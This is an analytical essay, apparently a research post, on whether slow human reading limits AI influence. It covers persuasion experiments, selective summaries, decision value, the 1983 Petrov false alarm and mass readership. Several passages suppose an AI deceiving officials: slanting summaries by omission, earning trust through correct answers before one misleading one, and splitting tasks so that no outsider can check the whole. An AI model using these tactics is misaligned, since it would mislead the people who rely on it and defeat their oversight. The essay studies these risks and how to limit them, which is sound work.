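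Shared knowledge can also let people convey much more in a short message. *What Needs to be Known* (Moore, 2025) describes someone at home who asks a relative where a lost object is. In a quiet room, the relative can answer "I do not know" with a nasal grunt, because both people know the question and the likely replies. Among strangers, or in a noisy street, the same answer would take several clear words.

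The same thing can happen with plans. The ministry might keep 64 emergency plans on file, each 60,000 words long and each already practised by its staff. If the plans are equally likely, the instruction "carry out plan 12" supplies six bits, since 2^6 is 64. The plan itself contains about 300,000 bits and would take more than four hours to read. The official doesn't have to read it, because the staff already know what to do.

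*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) includes this effect in a formula for the time people spend directing AI agents. When a person and an agent share more context, each new message carries more meaning, and in the limit they need to exchange only what is new about the task. The paper offers no measurements, so it remains unknown how quickly the time saved grows as they share more context.

A short phrase can only select a plan that somebody has already worked out and stored. The AI must still spell out every step of anything unfamiliar, but it could do so gradually. An assistant that drafts the ministry's procedures over several months gives people the details at a pace they can manage, and can later refer to any of those procedures in a line.

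### Choosing what a busy person reads

Because people read slowly, an AI can also influence them by choosing what to put in a summary. Suppose the ministry's experts have compared the two vaccines in a 50,000-word report. At 240 words a minute, the official would need almost three and a half hours to read it, so she asks the AI for a 200-word summary, which she can read in 50 seconds. The summary is 0.4% as long as the report, and the AI decides what it includes. If she could read the whole report in a minute, she would not need the summary.

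The AI could mislead her in this way without writing anything false. Say the report contains 40 findings of similar weight, 22 in favour of vaccine A and 18 in favour of B, and the summary has room for five. The AI picks five that favour B. Five findings drawn at random would all favour B only about once in 77 draws. An official who takes the summary for a fair sample will therefore conclude that the report strongly supports B, although it slightly supports A.

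A rule that the AI may only quote the report would not prevent this. If the report has 2,500 sentences of 20 words, the AI can choose ten of them in about 2.6 × 10^27 ways, so specifying one selection takes 91 bits. The official could look up each sentence and confirm that it is accurate, but the selection could still mislead her by omitting something in the 49,800 words she has not read.

She can protect herself to some extent. If the findings are equally long, she could read five at random in 26 minutes. There is a 98.7% chance that at least one would favour A, and finding one would show her that the summary was one-sided. She could also ask a different adviser for the best case for A and read it in another 50 seconds. Random checks help much less when a single finding matters more than all the rest. If one of the 40 findings reports a fatal side effect and the summary omits it, she has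 only a one in eight chance of finding it with five random checks.

Rankings allow the same kind of selection with hardly any text. Suppose 200 laboratories each send the ministry a 500-word grant application. Reading them all would take nearly seven hours, so the official asks the AI to rank them and reads only the top five, which takes a little over ten minutes. Even if she judges those five carefully, she may never learn that the best application was ranked 40th. The AI could choose from about 2.5 billion possible groups of five without writing anything in favour of any application.

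Human assistants who prepare summaries and shortlists have the same opportunity, and ministers have long depended on them. But many offices could use the same AI system. If that system tends to leave out a certain kind of evidence, officials in different offices may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

These calculations show how much choice a summariser has, but not how often a one-sided summary would change a decision, which depends on the reader. An official who has followed the vaccine trials for years may notice at once that an important result is missing, while a newcomer has only the five findings to judge by.

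## Persuasion experiments that slowed the AI to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, supported by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the second experiment, the researchers slowed an AI until it wrote about as little, and about as slowly, as a skilled human. This changed only the AI's rate of output, not its knowledge or training, so the result bears directly on the bandwidth argument.

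### The contest at full speed

In the first three experiments, each participant exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for a position on one of ten British policy questions. The partner was either a person or an AI, and nobody told the participants which. Participants could leave after the second turn, and the longest conversations had ten turns. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

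Participants rated their agreement with the position on three scales from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, and their attitude score is the average of the three. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is how much more its partners agreed with the position afterward than the control group did, adjusted for initial attitudes.

In Study 1, the AI competed with 132 members of the public, 87 people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, some of them from the world championships. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters also held about five practice conversations each. The AI was more persuasive than all three groups, beating the debaters by 6.0 points.

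The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54 words. The AI's lead could have come from this difference in speed and length, or from better arguments, wider knowledge or greater tact, and Study 1 alone cannot show which.

### Study 2

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by coaching the humans. They gave 43 elite debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Until then, the debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. After the coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

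The researchers then restricted the AI. They set targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, based on the debaters in Study 1. The delay was easy to impose, since a program could hold back each reply for a randomly varying time that averaged 92 seconds. Length was harder, because the models followed instructions about it only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. So the researchers gave each model a new target every day:

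ℓₜ = (Ē − pₜM̄ₜ) / (1 − pₜ)

Here Ē is the debaters' average length, M̄ₜ is the model's average so far, and pₜ is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations and the overall target is 51, the formula gives a target of (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words for the rest, which would bring the final average to 51. The correction always lagged slightly behind the model's behaviour, and the slowed AI averaged 55 words.

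With both restrictions in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to +1.6, so the slowed AI may have been slightly worse or slightly better than the debaters, but a lead as large as the original is very unlikely.

The table compares the four kinds of persuader. The reading times assume the usual 240 words a minute.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds of waiting before each reply | Seconds to read it | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
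|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 14 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 15 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 14 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 74 | – |

These experiments are the best evidence for the bandwidth argument. Restricting the flow of text made the same AI less persuasive and eliminated its entire advantage over skilled people. Anyone who thinks a clever enough writer can be as persuasive with few words as with many has to explain why these models could not.

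### Five times the text for 1.4 times the effect

However, the size of the loss is evidence against the argument. Compared with the control group, the unrestricted AI moved people by about 13.8 points and the slowed AI by about 9.6. The unrestricted AI's replies were 5.3 times as long (294 words versus 55), but its effect was only 1.4 times as large.

The first 55 words of each reply came with 9.6 points of persuasion, and the other 239 words, together with the faster delivery, added 4.2. Per word, the extra text added about a tenth as much. If every doubling of length adds the same amount, each one adds about 1.7 points, but two conditions are too few to establish such a curve. The comparison is also of single replies, and the ratio may differ for whole conversations because the number of replies varied.

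An earlier trial supports the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some participants read a single 200-word message from an AI while others talked with it, for nine minutes on average across the experiments. The conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive than the message for one model (41% more) and 3.60 points more persuasive for another (52% more). These figures imply that the single message, which takes 50 seconds to read, moved people by about seven points.

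A reader's slowness leaves room for a good deal of influence. In the debates, the bottleneck was the writer. Human debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, including the time they spent reading and thinking. That is 34 words a minute, about a seventh of the speed at which people read, so a participant waited a minute and a half for something that took 14 seconds to read. The unrestricted AI gained its advantage by using reading time that human writers had left empty.

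This gain cannot continue for long. Six replies of 294 words take over seven minutes to read, already half of a 14-minute conversation, and the participant also has to think and type. Six replies of 600 words would take 15 minutes. If the AI wrote still more, people would soon skim or leave, so slow reading does limit persuasion here. But the experiments suggest that this limit is well above what the best human persuaders achieve in the same medium.

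Hackenburg and colleagues slowed only the AI. The bandwidth argument is about readers, so the experiment tests it only indirectly, by showing how influence changes when less text reaches a person. The researchers also did not check how many of the 294 words people took in. If participants skimmed the long replies, the amount of text they took in grew by a factor of less than 5.3, and the persuasive effect per word read was greater than the ratio implies.

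### The number of claims

Restricting the AI also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think this explains most of the difference in persuasive effect. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was less than 1.5 points in either direction and could have been zero.

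The participants' ratings fit this explanation. After each conversation, they scored their partner on several scales from 0 to 100. Slowing the AI lowered its scores by about 11.8 points each for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned, but by only six or seven points for how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation. People also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human, but this evidently did not make up for the missing arguments.

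The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had already linked persuasion to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. They compared eight instructions for how the AI should argue, using 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Across all conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in effect, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

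At that rate, leaving out 25 claims should have reduced the slowed AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the models and participants were different, but the result is consistent with later claims in a conversation persuading less than earlier ones.

These results do not prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. A persuader who makes more claims probably differs in other ways too. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between three explanations, which matter a great deal for the bandwidth argument.

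Each claim may add a little to the persuasion, in which case influence depends on how much the reader takes in, as the argument supposes. Or a long list of claims may be more likely to include the one that this particular reader finds convincing. Most of the text would then be wasted, and an AI that knew the reader well enough could send the one effective claim in a single sentence. So far, knowing the reader has helped very little. In the 2025 experiments, giving the AI personal information about its partner never added more than one point. Finally, people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The AI would then benefit from text that the reader barely takes in, and influence would no longer depend on how much the reader absorbs.

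People's slowness can even help the AI, because checking a claim takes longer than reading it. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims average one every 23 seconds, and the participant spends part of that time typing. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive, but fact-checking rated only 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

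### Length and speed changed together

Study 2 both shortened and delayed the AI's replies, so its results don't show how much of the 4.2-point loss came from each change. Testing the changes separately would require two more versions of the AI, one that sends 294 words after a 92-second delay and another that sends 55 words immediately.

There are reasons to expect the length of a reply to affect persuasion by itself. A short reply has room for fewer claims, and when Hackenburg and colleagues included the numbers of claims and words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied only length and found that longer arguments were generally more persuasive, though very long ones could dilute the effect. But the readers in that study were other AI models, which do not get tired or bored, so the result is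 weak evidence about people.

Someone who waits 92 seconds for every reply may lose interest, or may use the time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to argue back in their heads. Psychologists generally find that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much thought, so by this explanation the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans'. But among participants who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had, although both shares were small.

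If short replies caused most of the loss in persuasion, an office that worries about its staff being talked into things could cap the length of an AI's answers and still get them immediately. If the delay caused most of it, the office would do better to make its staff wait before they respond. Study 2 supports doing both together but doesn't show which to choose over the other.

### From opinions to actions

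Giving a rating on a scale is quite different from making a decision. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and e-mail address after a conversation averaging seven minutes. In the second of two studies, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

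Of eight strategies, the one that packed the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Across versions of the AI, how far it moved opinions had no detectable correlation with how many people it got to sign. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

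That makes it risky to assume that the result of Study 2 applies to behaviour. If facts don't get people to sign, limiting an AI to 12 claims might barely change its effect on signatures. This is a guess, because none of these experiments had a slowed AI collect signatures.

In Study 4 of the main report, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. The control group again had a neutral conversation. Compared with that group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

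Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so it was still supplying information, though not facts about a political issue. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about. The largest gap was in helping people form a plan to act, followed by leading them from a small commitment to a bigger one. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Study 4 also had no slowed AI, so the AI's threefold advantage there is not evidence for or against the importance of text volume.

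In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), a writer for the research group Forethought, argues that the claim about donations is substantially overstated because canvassers were competing over fractions of a pound. When participants received another £1 to divide four and a half months later, the experimenters could no longer detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

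### Which comparison is fair

Linch describes Study 2 as helping the humans and handicapping the AI until the two sides tied. On that view, the tie is weak evidence about the AI, because nobody would slow it down in practice. A debater might object instead that a contest hardly tests persuasive skill when one side is allowed to write five times as much as the other, and that only the slowed AI met her on equal terms.

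Both comparisons are fair, for different purposes. The unrestricted AI is the version people use, so its results are the better guide to what will happen to someone who talks to an AI. Slowing the AI down tests whether it chooses its words better than a skilled human, and it does about as well. Both are relevant to the bandwidth argument, which concerns what changes when text arrives faster or slower.

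The chat rules also held the humans back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and they stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans. In an ordinary text campaign, a canvasser can paste 300 words from a file of prepared answers in a few seconds. Letting the human persuaders do the same might remove some of the AI's advantage without slowing the AI, but the experiment did not test this.

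*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven older studies and, as Linch reports, found no significant difference between humans and AI. But according to the meta-analysis, most research uses simple one-off tasks, such as having people rate a single fixed message. In such tasks the human has already finished writing, so the AI gains nothing from being fast. This result would be expected if the AI's advantage comes mainly from producing text quickly, though the models in those studies were also older and weaker.

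The participants in all of these trials had agreed to read and were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that 14 minutes of sustained conversation is hard to obtain outside a paid survey. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, winning over one voter costs between $48 and $75 with an AI and about $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign seeking small shifts among many voters, but it is far smaller than one would expect given that an AI writes hundreds of times faster than a canvasser.

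Attention is a separate limit from reading speed, because people who aren't paying attention won't read at all. It matters most for an AI that has to seek out its audience. An official who asks an AI which vaccine to buy is already paying attention. She probably knows more about vaccines than a survey participant knows about a randomly assigned policy, which should make her harder to persuade, though no trial here tested anyone like her. But she will sign the order the same afternoon, so it hardly matters to the result if the AI's effect on her opinion fades by the following summer.

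## Why a few bits can have large consequences

The main objection to the bandwidth argument is that the number of bits in a message is a poor guide to the effects of acting on it. A person may need only two seconds to read an order to close a hospital. Whether the order takes effect depends on her authority to close hospitals, not on her reading speed.

### Singling out an unlikely act

A message steers a person when it leads her to do something that she probably would not have done otherwise. The less likely the act was, the more the message has to specify. *Surprisal* measures how much. To single out an option that had prior probability p takes

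log₂(1/p) bits

An option with a one in 1,024 chance has a surprisal of ten bits. Entropy is the average surprisal of the options, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the official at the health ministry has to recall a batch of vaccine about once in a thousand days. If 1,000 batches are in use and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, the chance that she will recall batch 417 on a given day is about one in a million. If she must also fetch replacements from one of 1,000 warehouses, the chance that she will recall a particular batch and use a particular warehouse is about one in a billion.

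| What she does today | Prior probability | Bits | Seconds at ten bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls some batch | one in a thousand | 10.0 | 1 |
| Recalls batch 417 | one in a million | 19.9 | 2 |
| Recalls batch 417 and replaces it from warehouse 86 | one in a billion | 29.9 | 3 |

Each further thousandfold increase in the number of options adds only one second. Singling out one person from eight billion takes 33 bits. An order in English would not be much slower. "Recall batch 417 and replace it from warehouse 86" has nine words, which take a little over two seconds to read at the usual speed.

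The table applies only if the official understands the message and is ready to act on it. Surprisal measures what the message has to specify, but not what would make her willing to obey it. A stranger who received the same nine words would ignore them.

Her willingness depends largely on how often such messages have been right. Suppose a batch is faulty once in a thousand days, and the AI reports every faulty one. If it also raises a false alarm once in a hundred days, only one warning in eleven is genuine, and she would be wise to test the batch before recalling it. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, ten warnings in eleven are genuine, and she may act at once. The warning is worded the same in both cases. She could not confirm the lower false-alarm rate from her own experience, because 10,000 days is 27 years, so she would have to rely on tests of the AI or on what other ministries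 had found.

An AI often needs many bits to make a reader willing to act, which is a point in favor of the bandwidth argument. In the persuasion experiments, where people had no particular reason to act, even six long replies from an AI moved opinions by only about 14 points out of 100. But the AI can send those bits before the message that matters, earning trust through months of correct answers. Often it hardly has to earn trust, because the ministry bought the AI in order to follow its advice. The reader's trust and readiness to act then limit what a short message can do more than the number of bits does.

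### What an answer is worth

*Information in Games and Decision-Making* (2007), an online notebook, notes that decision theorists and information theorists seem to use the word "information" differently. In information theory it is a number, such as how much knowing one variable would shorten the encoding of another, while in decision theory it is closer to what a person knows about the state of the world. That knowledge is valuable because of what she can do with it, so *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines the value of a signal as the utility a person can expect if she sees the signal and then takes the best action.

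To find what an answer adds, one subtracts the expected result of the best act without the answer from the expected result of the best act with it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) sets this out formally. A decision problem assigns a utility U(a, ω) to each act a in each state of the world ω. Someone who gives each state a probability p(ω) chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and so obtains

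V(p) = maxₐ Σ p(ω) U(a, ω)

An answer changes her probabilities. Its value is the average of V over the beliefs she may hold after hearing it, minus V for her current belief. Unlike entropy, this value depends on the utilities.

Suppose a mayor must decide one evening whether to evacuate a riverside district. The chance of a flood that night is 1%. Evacuating causes a loss of 2 units but prevents any further loss. If a flood catches people at home, the loss is 1,000 units.

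Without a forecast, leaving people at home costs 10 on average, so the mayor should evacuate and pay 2. Now suppose an AI can tell her correctly whether the flood will come. She evacuates only if it will, which reduces her average cost to 1% of 2, or 0.02. The answer is therefore worth 1.98. The number of bits it carries, on average, is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08

The figure is low because the answer will almost certainly be "no flood", which the mayor largely expected, so its surprisal is only 0.014 bits. The rare answer "flood" has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. If the AI falsely answers "no flood" and she believes it, the flood will cost the town 1,000, which is 998 more than evacuating would have cost.

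The next table compares four situations. In the last three, the mayor fully trusts what the AI tells her.

| Forecast | Bits about the flood, on average | Average cost | Compared with no forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | – |
| Always true | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.98 better |
| Always "no flood" | 0 | 10.00 | 8.00 worse |
| Always the opposite of the truth | 0.08 | 11.98 | 9.98 worse |

The reversed forecast carries as many bits as the true one, as with the AI that always named the worse vaccine. The AI that always answers "no flood" gives no information about the river, but it still does damage because the mayor mistakes its answer for a forecast and stops evacuating.

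*Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2024) similarly distinguishes a message's "pragmatic information" from its value. Pragmatic information is the degree to which a message changes the probabilities of the receiver's decisions, measured in bits. Value is measured in dollars or some other unit that matters to the receiver. The formula for pragmatic information gives the same result for useful messages and for disinformation, because it measures how much the receiver's decisions change, not whether they improve. However, a set of messages with no pragmatic information cannot be useful, because it leaves those decisions unchanged.

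If the river ran through a large city and all the mayor's losses were a thousand times larger, evacuation would cost 2,000 and a flood without an evacuation would cost a million. The true answer would be worth 1,980, and believing a false "no flood" would cost 998,000 more than evacuating. The answer would still carry 0.08 bits, because the probabilities would not change, and she could read it just as quickly.

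A forecast can carry more bits and still be worth less. If the river floods every second night, a true forecast carries a full bit, about twelve times as much as before. But it is worth only 1 in the original units, because the mayor would otherwise have evacuated every night, and the forecast only lets her skip the unnecessary half of those evacuations.

The value also depends on how many decisions the answer affects. Suppose the mayor must also decide whether to close a bridge, at a cost of 1, to prevent a loss of 500 if a flood catches traffic on it. The forecast is worth another 0.99 for that decision, which brings its total value to 2.97 for the same 0.08 bits. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* makes the general point that information is worth more in one problem than in another if the first is equivalent to the second with a separate decision added. Information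 is worth nothing to people who have no decision to make with it. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) gives the example of a stock market forecast for people who do not buy stocks.

Statisticians have used both kinds of measure since the 1950s. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) recounts that David Blackwell compared experiments by how much they reduce expected loss, while Dennis Lindley compared them by Shannon's mutual information. Morris DeGroot later generalised entropy and mutual information to account for any loss function. A defender of the bandwidth argument could use DeGroot's version, but would then have to specify the losses, which reading speed does not measure.

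Bits do limit the benefit of information in one important case, that of organisms in an uncertain environment. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) prove that a cue about the environment can increase fitness by at most the environment's entropy, and that in certain cases the increase equals the mutual information between the cue and the environment.

Fitness here means the long-run growth rate on a logarithmic scale. For example, a desert plant might produce seeds that each suit either wet years or dry ones, with both kinds of year equally common. Without a cue about the coming year, it does best to produce half of each and lose half its seeds every year. A perfect cue, which carries one bit of information, lets it produce only the right kind, so twice as many survive. The most that one bit can add is therefore one doubling per generation.

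This result does little to support the bandwidth argument. Doublings compound, so after 20 generations the plant with the cue would have about a million times as many descendants as one without it. The bound also depends on measuring benefits as growth rates. The mayor instead adds up deaths and damage from one night, and the river's entropy doesn't limit that total.

### How a message sets off larger forces

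The work that follows a message usually draws on resources the sender does not have. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause that help explain this. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly brings it about, while a structuring cause is the reason the trigger has that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because without them moving the mouse would have no effect on the screen.

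The recall of batch 417 has the same form. The AI's nine words trigger the official's order, which triggers telephone calls and lorry journeys. The structuring causes include the law that lets the ministry recall vaccines, the money in its budget and the training of the warehouse staff. The message selects one of the organisation's possible actions, and the organisation supplies the labour and fuel. The official's trust in the AI is also a structuring cause, because it explains why she acts on the message.

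A signal can be very short if people have prepared for it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* takes its title from the lanterns that patriots hung in a Boston church tower in 1775 to signal whether British troops were leaving by land or by water. The choice between one lantern and two conveyed at most one bit. Riders and militiamen had agreed on the code beforehand, and they did the rest of the work.

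The bandwidth argument is about what an AI can bring about, so the consequences count as the message's influence even though the power to act belongs to the ministry or the militia. If the nine words had named batch 418, the lorries would have collected different vaccine. Who holds the power may still matter for deciding who is responsible.

Dretske's distinction also suggests two ways to limit the consequences. One is to restrict the trigger by capping the length of the AI's answers. The other is to change the structure, for example with a rule that every recall needs a second signature, or that no single order can destroy more than a tenth of the stock. Such a rule reduces the damage that a mistaken message can do, even if the message is only one bit long.

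An AI may also affect the structure. If it helps draft the ministry's emergency procedures, one of them might be to close every clinic in a region when a code word arrives. The staff will have agreed to follow that procedure before anybody sends the code word.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, the console also displayed a "3", the highest grade of reliability.

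The alert was a very short message, consisting of a number of missiles and a grade. If such an alarm sounded on one night in a thousand, its surprisal was about ten bits, which a person could process in about a second at the usual estimate of human throughput. Petrov later told the journalist David Hoffman that his team spent 15 seconds in shock. He reached his judgement less than five minutes after the alert began. Almost none of that time can have been spent reading, and a faster reader would have faced the same decision.

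The danger came from the chain of command above Petrov. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the general staff, who would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliating. Relations with the United States were so bad that a surprise attack seemed possible. A false report of an attack would therefore have reached an organisation that had prepared for years to respond to a real one.

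Petrov decided the alarm was false. Chatham House lists several of his reasons. Radar and telescopes had not confirmed the launches. He did not believe the Americans would attack from only one base or with so few missiles. The grade of "3" made him more suspicious, because he thought the system could not achieve such certainty under those conditions. He had been debugging its main computer for weeks and knew it had flaws. He wasn't certain, though, and later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50".

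Petrov's knowledge of wars and computers therefore mattered at least as much as what he read on the console. He doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, which fitted a malfunction better than a first strike. If he had treated the message simply as an instruction, the same few bits would have led him to give his superiors a different report.

*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) suggests that the satellite mistook sunlight for the hot gases of a missile. The sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana had lined up, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensor. As more clouds caught the light, the system counted more launches. If so, the fifth report was no better evidence than the first, since all five had the same cause. An independent view helps more than another report from the same sensor, and the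 Soviet Union apparently dealt with the problem the following year by assigning a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields, so that at least one of the two views would be free of reflections.

Popular accounts often overstate Petrov's role by crediting him with saving the world. Chatham House describes Soviet policy as launching under attack, not merely on a warning. If he had confirmed the alarm, the likely danger was a preliminary command to prepare the system for a launch order. Officers above him could still have recognised the error. The satellites' reports may also have gone to the general staff automatically, so he may not have been the only person considering them. But nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted to a confirmed attack, and he could not have known at the time.

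The outcome also depended partly on luck. Petrov was filling in for a sick colleague that night, and Chatham House suggests that an officer without his scientific background might have examined the data less critically. Less than four weeks earlier, human judgement had failed in a similar situation. Soviet controllers mistook a Korean airliner that had strayed off course for an American spy plane. The fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, a possible sign of a civilian aircraft, but this did not alarm the controllers. He was ordered to fire and obeyed, killing all 269 people on board.

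American systems produced false warnings too. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes several from 1979 and 1980, caused by computer tests and worn-out chips. Nobody launched a missile, but the warnings led bomber and missile forces to take alert actions and affected the emergency airborne command post.

These systems were much simpler than a modern AI, and none was trying to deceive anyone. Petrov could reason about a mechanical fault that he partly understood. An AI trying to convince him of an attack might have reported hundreds of missiles from many bases, with a more plausible reliability rating, without needing a longer report.

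### Many readers and long periods

An AI that barely affects each reader can still have a large effect if it has many readers. Suppose a voter is equally likely to choose either of two candidates, and an AI's answer raises the chance that she will choose the first from 50% to 51%. The uncertainty about her vote falls by only about 0.0003 bits, from 1 bit to 0.9997, even though she may have read several paragraphs.

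If the AI does this to ten million voters, the first candidate can expect 100,000 more votes. The changes in uncertainty add up to about 2,900 bits, an amount one person could take in within five minutes. If the voters were ten million independent coin tosses, the total would vary randomly by only about 1,600 votes either way, so the shift would turn an even contest into a practically certain win. But most real voters have firm preferences, rival campaigns push in the other direction, and the attitude shifts in the persuasion experiments mostly faded within months. The example shows only that an effect too small to notice in one person can decide a close vote.

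The largest AI systems already have enough readers for small effects to matter. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If each of them read one 300-word answer a week, at about 1,500 bits, they would together receive up to 1.5 trillion bits a week. That averages about 2.5 million bits per second, as much as 250,000 people could take in by reading continuously at ten bits per second.

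Time has a similar effect. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who took in information day and night for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. They say this person learns at the pace of a Speed Cards champion, but their calculation uses ten bits per second. At the champion's 17.7 bits per second, the total would be about 7 gigabytes, which would still fit on a cheap memory stick.

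The few gigabytes a person learns in a lifetime include everything she takes in from parents, teachers, books and friends. That is enough for her to learn a language and a profession, and to acquire most of her political and religious beliefs. If such a narrow channel prevented large influence, as the bandwidth argument claims, nobody's upbringing could have had much effect on them.

A person would spend only part of that lifetime reading an AI's answers. Someone who reads them for an hour a day at ten bits per second takes in 36,000 bits a day, or about 1.6 megabytes in a year. This is about 6% of what she could take in if she is awake for 16 hours a day. Other people and her own experience influence her the rest of the time, though not all in the same direction.

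The total number of bits that readers receive can be misleading, because an AI has fewer options when it must send everyone the same message than when it can send each person a different one. If an AI sends the letter A or B to ten officials, and all ten must receive the same letter, it can choose between only two results. If it can choose each official's letter separately, it has 2^10, or 1,024, possible results. Likewise, a billion people who read the same 1,500-bit answer receive 1.5 trillion bits between them, but the AI has made only 1,500 bits' worth of choices.

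A single message to many readers can have large consequences because everyone acts on it at once. Suppose 1,000 mayors each use a separate forecaster that fails one night in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about ten towns will get a bad forecast on a typical night, and the chance that all 1,000 will is negligible. If the mayors all use one AI with the same failure rate, every town will get a bad forecast on about one night in a hundred, and none will on the other nights. The average number of bad forecasts is the same, but neighbouring towns can't help each other when they all get one on the same night.

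An AI can divide up a complicated task by sending people different messages. The million-bit design that would take one reader more than a day could be split among a hundred people, who would each read a hundredth of it in under 17 minutes. They would then need time to fit their work together, and one of them might notice what the parts are for. Different messages are also harder for outsiders to check than one answer sent to a billion people, because a misleading answer to one official may never reach a second reader.

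### Most messages decide very little

The best defense of the bandwidth argument is that examples such as floods and nuclear alarms are unusual. Most of what people read does not affect any important decision, and most readers could not do much harm if it did. A flood forecast is vital to the mayor of the threatened town but has little practical use to someone in another country. A random bit from all the text that AI systems produce would almost certainly have trivial consequences.

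Suppose the ministry official reads 1,500 bits from the AI on each of 220 working days, or 330,000 bits a year. If only one of her decisions that year is a choice between two vaccines for ten million people, that choice accounts for at most one of those bits. The rest concern wording, background and smaller matters such as printer paper.

If an AI's mistakes fall at random, most of them will concern minor matters such as printer paper, so there is good reason to expect modest consequences. There is much less reason to expect this if the AI is trying to bring about a particular result, because it can answer every minor question correctly and mislead the official only about the vaccines. Her year of good experience with its other answers would make her more likely to believe the misleading one.

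The AI's opportunities would still be limited, because in the locked room it cannot choose who comes in or what they ask, and it may wait years for a question that matters. The point about powerful readers is also partly right, since few people can order a mass evacuation or change a country's interest rate, and those who can usually have advisers, rivals and rules that require someone else's agreement. Petrov's superiors were a safeguard of this kind, whether or not they would have caught the error.

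But these safeguards come from how people distribute authority, and slow reading contributes little to them. If everybody read ten times as fast, no more people would have the power to order an evacuation. More people would gain large powers, without reading any faster, if they could start large operations by approving work that machines then carry out.

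## What a limit on bits does guarantee

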